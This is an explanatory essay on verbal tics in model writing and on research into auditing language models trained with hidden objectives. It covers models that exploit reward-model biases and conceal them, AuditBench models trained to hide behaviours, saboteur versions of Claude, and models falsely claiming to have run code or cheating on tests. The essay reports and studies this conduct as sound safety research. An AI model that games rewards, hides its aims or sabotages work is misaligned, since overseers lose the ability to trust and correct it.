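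Banning one overused word can make another overused. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara 70% of the time, Elena 20% of the time and something else otherwise. If a complete ban on "Elara" leaves the other names in proportion, Elena's share rises to 67%, and readers soon tire of that name instead. FTPO reduces this risk by raising the probability of several alternatives together, whereas DPO raises one per example.

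Paech and colleagues expected new overused phrases to replace some of the banned ones. According to the settings file for their 2,000-phrase run, a second pass can catch phrases that become overused after the first ban, but the file sets the number of new phrases to ban in that pass to zero. The removal rates in the table also cover only phrases already on the list. The variety of words hardly fell with FTPO, so no single substitute can have come to dominate the vocabulary, but a few new favourites could have gone undetected. Claude Opus 5.5 picked up some new stock phrases when it lost many of Opus 5's.

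Changing the reward could prevent a tic that other methods have to suppress later, but it is the least tested of the four methods on stock phrases. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' bias toward jargon but did not train a chatbot with them. Weakening a habit that the model already has requires a reward that penalizes it. With β at 0.1, the formula for a small bonus gives a penalty of about 0.23 for cutting the odds of a phrase by 90%. A penalty triggered whenever a program detects the phrase would also apply to justified contrasts.

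The choice of grader also matters. In the essay *On slop*, an AI grader chose a revised paragraph that the writer thought was worse than the original. The writer then combined a mechanical counter with several critics, each looking for one kind of fault. *On slop* reports that the slop score usually fell to about zero after six rounds of revision. This was a small trial that revised finished paragraphs and did not train a model, but training a model with the first grader would have rewarded the prose the writer was trying to remove.

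### Whether reward produced the construction

Boggia thinks human feedback is probably the main cause, because raters like answers that sound confident and an emphatic correction sounds confident. Boggia is extending Juzek and Ward's work on single words to a whole construction, and says this is an inference. The study measured three models from one developer after all their training, with no base model for comparison.

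The amount of overuse is at least compatible with this explanation. If we treat the rates as odds and set β to 0.1, raters would need to prefer the construction about 55 times in 100 to produce a 6.3-fold rise, and only 52 times in 100 to produce the doubling in oratory.

Imitation could produce the same result. The web contains a lot of advertising and motivational writing, and example answers used in fine-tuning may contain the pattern too. Boggia cites earlier research which found that instruction-tuned models differ more from people in rhetorical style than base models do. As with Llama's "underscore", that comparison can't separate the effect of example answers from the effect of reward.

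Another suggestion is that a model corrects itself because it writes from left to right and cannot delete a word. Boggia considers this a minor cause, since a well-trained model usually produces the right word the first time.

Neither Boggia nor Paech and colleagues tested whether a reward produces the construction, but Boggia has published 797 training pairs that would help. Each contains an emphatic and a plain version of the same content, which makes them close to counterfactual pairs. Scoring them with several open reward models would show whether those models score the emphatic version higher, and by how much. Counting the construction in the saved versions of OLMo would show at which stage of training it became more common.

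## A model with planted quirks and the teams who looked for them

When users notice a habit in a released model, researchers have to work backwards to its cause. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers chose the cause themselves. They gave a model dozens of quirks that all came from it, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

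### How the researchers planted the quirks

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, in two stages. The first was further pretraining on text that included fake documents about a nonexistent Oxford University paper. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Real reward models do have biases, such as toward lists and long answers, but Anthropic made up these 52.

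In the second stage, Anthropic used supervised fine-tuning and RL to train the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic held out the other five, so the model's training text described them but the model was never rewarded for acting on them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published its training data. They used three stages:

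1. They fine-tuned Llama on Anthropic's invented documents.
2. The model wrote six answers to each of many ordinary requests, four of them under instructions to maximize a reward model's score. An answer's reward was the number of biases that it had a clear opportunity to apply and did apply. DPO then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest.
3. Claude interrogated the model about its motives, and DPO trained the model to prefer answers that concealed them.

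The researchers removed every second-stage example where a classifier found that a held-out bias applied or could have applied. The third stage matches one of the 52 supposed biases, a penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. This match is probably why they count 46 trained biases and not 47.

### Quirks that never earned a reward

The model also acted on the held-out biases. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues tested five trained and five held-out biases with 100 questions each. After training on the documents, the model already acted on some of the held-out biases. Preference training made it do so more often, although no example rewarded those biases.

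A second version, trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers, acted on the trained biases more than before, but it acted on the held-out biases less than the model that had only read the documents.

This may be an accident of the filtering. If the filter missed some recipes where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, a model trained to imitate them would learn to leave the bias out. DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, so the model learns nothing about a held-out bias from a pair in which neither answer shows it. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that imitation teaches only separate habits while preference training teaches something more general.

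### A habit or a general aim

A model might add chocolate to recipes out of habit, because training made chocolate more likely there. It might also have a general aim of pleasing the scorer, and add chocolate because it has learned that the scorer likes it. The recipe looks the same either way. When the model gets new information about the scorer, it should behave in new ways if it has the general aim, but carry on as before if it only has the habit.

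The held-out biases are evidence against the idea that the model learned 46 unrelated habits. In the formula for a small bonus, δ is zero for a behaviour that earns no bonus, so its odds should change only if training on other behaviours affects it. That could happen without the model having an aim. All the biases came from the same documents, and the model may simply have learned to do whatever those documents described.

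A better test uses a bias from outside the documents. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed that reward models favored a new feature, such as bullet points or a certain word. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained that feature. In control versions, the article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer.

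A model that copies any preference it reads about would do equally well in both versions. In Anthropic's original model, the gap in favour of reward models widened by 11 percentage points during training, which is fair evidence of a general aim. In the Llama replication, the gap grew only slightly and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama's success on the held-out biases may therefore come more from the documents than from an interest in reward models.

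An even more convincing test would be to tell the model that reward models now penalize chocolate. If it kept adding chocolate, that would suggest a habit. If it stopped, that would suggest it had been adding chocolate to get higher scores from reward models.

The goblin metaphors look more like a habit than an aim. Ordinary reinforcement, with a persona that spread beyond its prompt, can explain them, and OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that its models had any information about what the Nerdy reward favoured. The three behaviours that Anthropic linked to a grader in Mythos 5 are closer to an aim, because they became rarer when researchers weakened the model's internal representation of a grader.

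Deleting chocolate recipes from the training data might remove a chocolate habit. But if the model has a general aim, its other quirks would remain, and it could pick up new ones whenever it learned of another preference.

### Four teams and their methods

The four teams did not know the model's aim or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find the aim. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

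A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation $h$ from a few items in a large dictionary of directions $d_i$. A common version is

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b),\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_i f_i d_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero. Each direction is a feature, and researchers guess its meaning by reading the passages where it is active. An auditor has reason to investigate if a feature for flaws in reward models is active while the model writes an omelette recipe.

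In the Llama replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the quirks share a mechanism. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not report switching it off to see whether the quirks disappeared together, and did not test whether an auditor would have recognized its importance.

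Unusual prompts work by taking the model out of the assistant's role, because concealment training mostly covers what it says as an assistant. An auditor can ask the model to write the user's next message, or to continue a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. In Anthropic's model, the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At the higher rate, 20 samples have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing answer. Both methods failed on the replication after its concealment training.

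Searching the training data is the most direct method. A team that has noticed the model putting chocolate in recipes can search for documents about that habit, which lead to the invented Oxford paper.

The SAEs may have worked partly as another way to search the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an earlier finding that AI auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on text without them. Needing that text is less of a problem for a developer, which usually has its own training data, than for an outside auditor.

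### AI agents as auditors

People can attempt this audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore gave the audit to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the model's hidden aim in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

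If four independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Pooling many agents did no better than that, so either the agents tended to fail in the same way or the combining process did not always select the right answer. The most useful tools were again interpretability and searching the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents a natural language autoencoder, a tool that did not need the training data. One copy of the model turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and another turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat h(z)$. RL rewards the first copy with $-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$, so an explanation scores well if it preserves enough information to rebuild the activation.

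Agents with this tool sometimes found the aim without access to the invented documents. Explanations from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, and some named the Oxford study. Those from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. This fits a model that represents a general aim first and then the behaviour that serves it. However, the tool often gets details wrong. The copy of the model that writes the explanations had also been trained on the Oxford documents before it became part of the tool, so some mentions may come from that training rather than from the activation.

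The explanations have their own verbal habit of putting short paragraphs under bold headings. The researchers began the training with summaries written by Claude in this style, and it persisted through RL even though the reward was for accuracy. The quality of the writing declined, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find unsurprising because nothing rewarded good writing.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

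A method that works on one model may not work on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model to conceal it in one of two ways. According to Anthropic, models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts before concealment training. The stronger concealment method, KTO, uses examples of both confession and concealment, and cut the rate to under 2%.

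An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives some of the results.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
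| Text completion with generated prompts | The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads results from automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A vector pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

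In the best three rows, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the agent had to write its own, and the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

SAEs gave little benefit on average. They did help the agent find a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation, which it identified in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and only 1 without. But the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs on the same models when it used prefilling with generated prompts.

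Honesty steering did so badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version of the tool had success rates of about 83% to 91% on the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. A low score on such a benchmark can therefore mean that the tool was poorly made, not that the idea behind it is wrong.

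### Asking the model to describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, then trained one small add-on that made every copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new copy and ask the copy what is unusual about its behaviour.

With this tool, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but AuditBench now reports 58% for text completion, so the lead may be only about one percentage point.

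They also tried it on the Llama replication of Anthropic's model. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 biases with the add-on, including one that had been held out, and 2 without it. None of its answers mentioned trying to please a reward model. The add-on may have learned to report single behaviours and not the reasons for them, or Llama may have mostly learned habits, as its weak result with the news articles suggests.

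The add-on also produces false reports. When it was applied to the original model, which had no planted quirks, it tended to describe behaviours from its own training examples.

Another method looks directly for favoured words. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's output probabilities with those of another version to find the tokens that training affected most. On a model with the 52 biases, the highest-ranked tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in one of the biases) and "AI". The method suits verbal tics well because the auditor does not have to guess the word in advance, but it requires a version of the model without the habit.

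### The behaviours that were hardest to find

A model's training affected the results more than most of the tools did. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with stronger concealment training. On those harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

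Behaviours that appear in most answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find by chatting. A strong concern for animal welfare was also easy to find this way, and the agent identified it in 60 of 64 runs without extra tools.

Behaviours that depend on context were harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, so an agent that never claimed to work there was unlikely to notice. User sampling solved this because the model wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one type of model and 14 of 16 on another.

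Some behaviours were visible but easy to misread. One group of models became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, a habit close to a verbal tic. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. Another group cheated on programming tests. SAEs picked out features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

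### An audit with innocent models

The auditors in these tests knew there was something to find. AuditBench, for example, instructs the agent to identify the planted behaviour. Such an auditor can follow up on every odd answer, while someone checking an ordinary model has to decide whether an odd answer means anything.

False alarms matter much more when few models have a quirk. Suppose an audit flags 60% of models with a hidden quirk and 15% of those without one. If half of the models have a quirk, 80% of the flags are correct, but if only one in 50 has a quirk, 7.5% are.

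Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to judge the models.

The researcher classified all five correctly, which someone guessing at random would do once in 32 attempts. The automated agent's report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage, but it didn't stand out in the averages because even the innocent models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

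The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, which made the test easier in one way than Anthropic's original game. But the innocent models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. All three would have stood out next to a released model.

### Are planted quirks easier to find?

Most researchers plant a quirk by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, while an accidental tic develops alongside everything else the model learns. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this difference matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

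They then used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This method identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's normal preference training, which is closer to how an accidental tic would arise. It was 16.3% when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Developers often train on answers from other models, so tools that do well on standard planted quirks may do much worse on real ones.

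But planting a quirk can also damage the model, which can make the quirk harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning to retrain 80 models that followed a hidden decision rule. The new versions were better at ordinary conversation. The logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer's activations favour, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

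Few audits have been tested on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried two. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should need less training to show it openly. The measure is

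$$R=\frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it did not run, though finding prompts that trigger this takes a large search. With 5% of the parameters in training, $R$ was 0.64 for such claims. $R$ was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors the same search had not found in the model.

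One of the comparisons used an artificial verbal tic. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so openly when training could change 5% of its parameters. It needed at least 25% to learn to mention birds in almost every sentence, which it had no known tendency to do. A developer could use the same test to check whether a model still has a suppressed goblin habit, without knowing which prompts bring it out. But the developer would have to suspect that particular habit first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.
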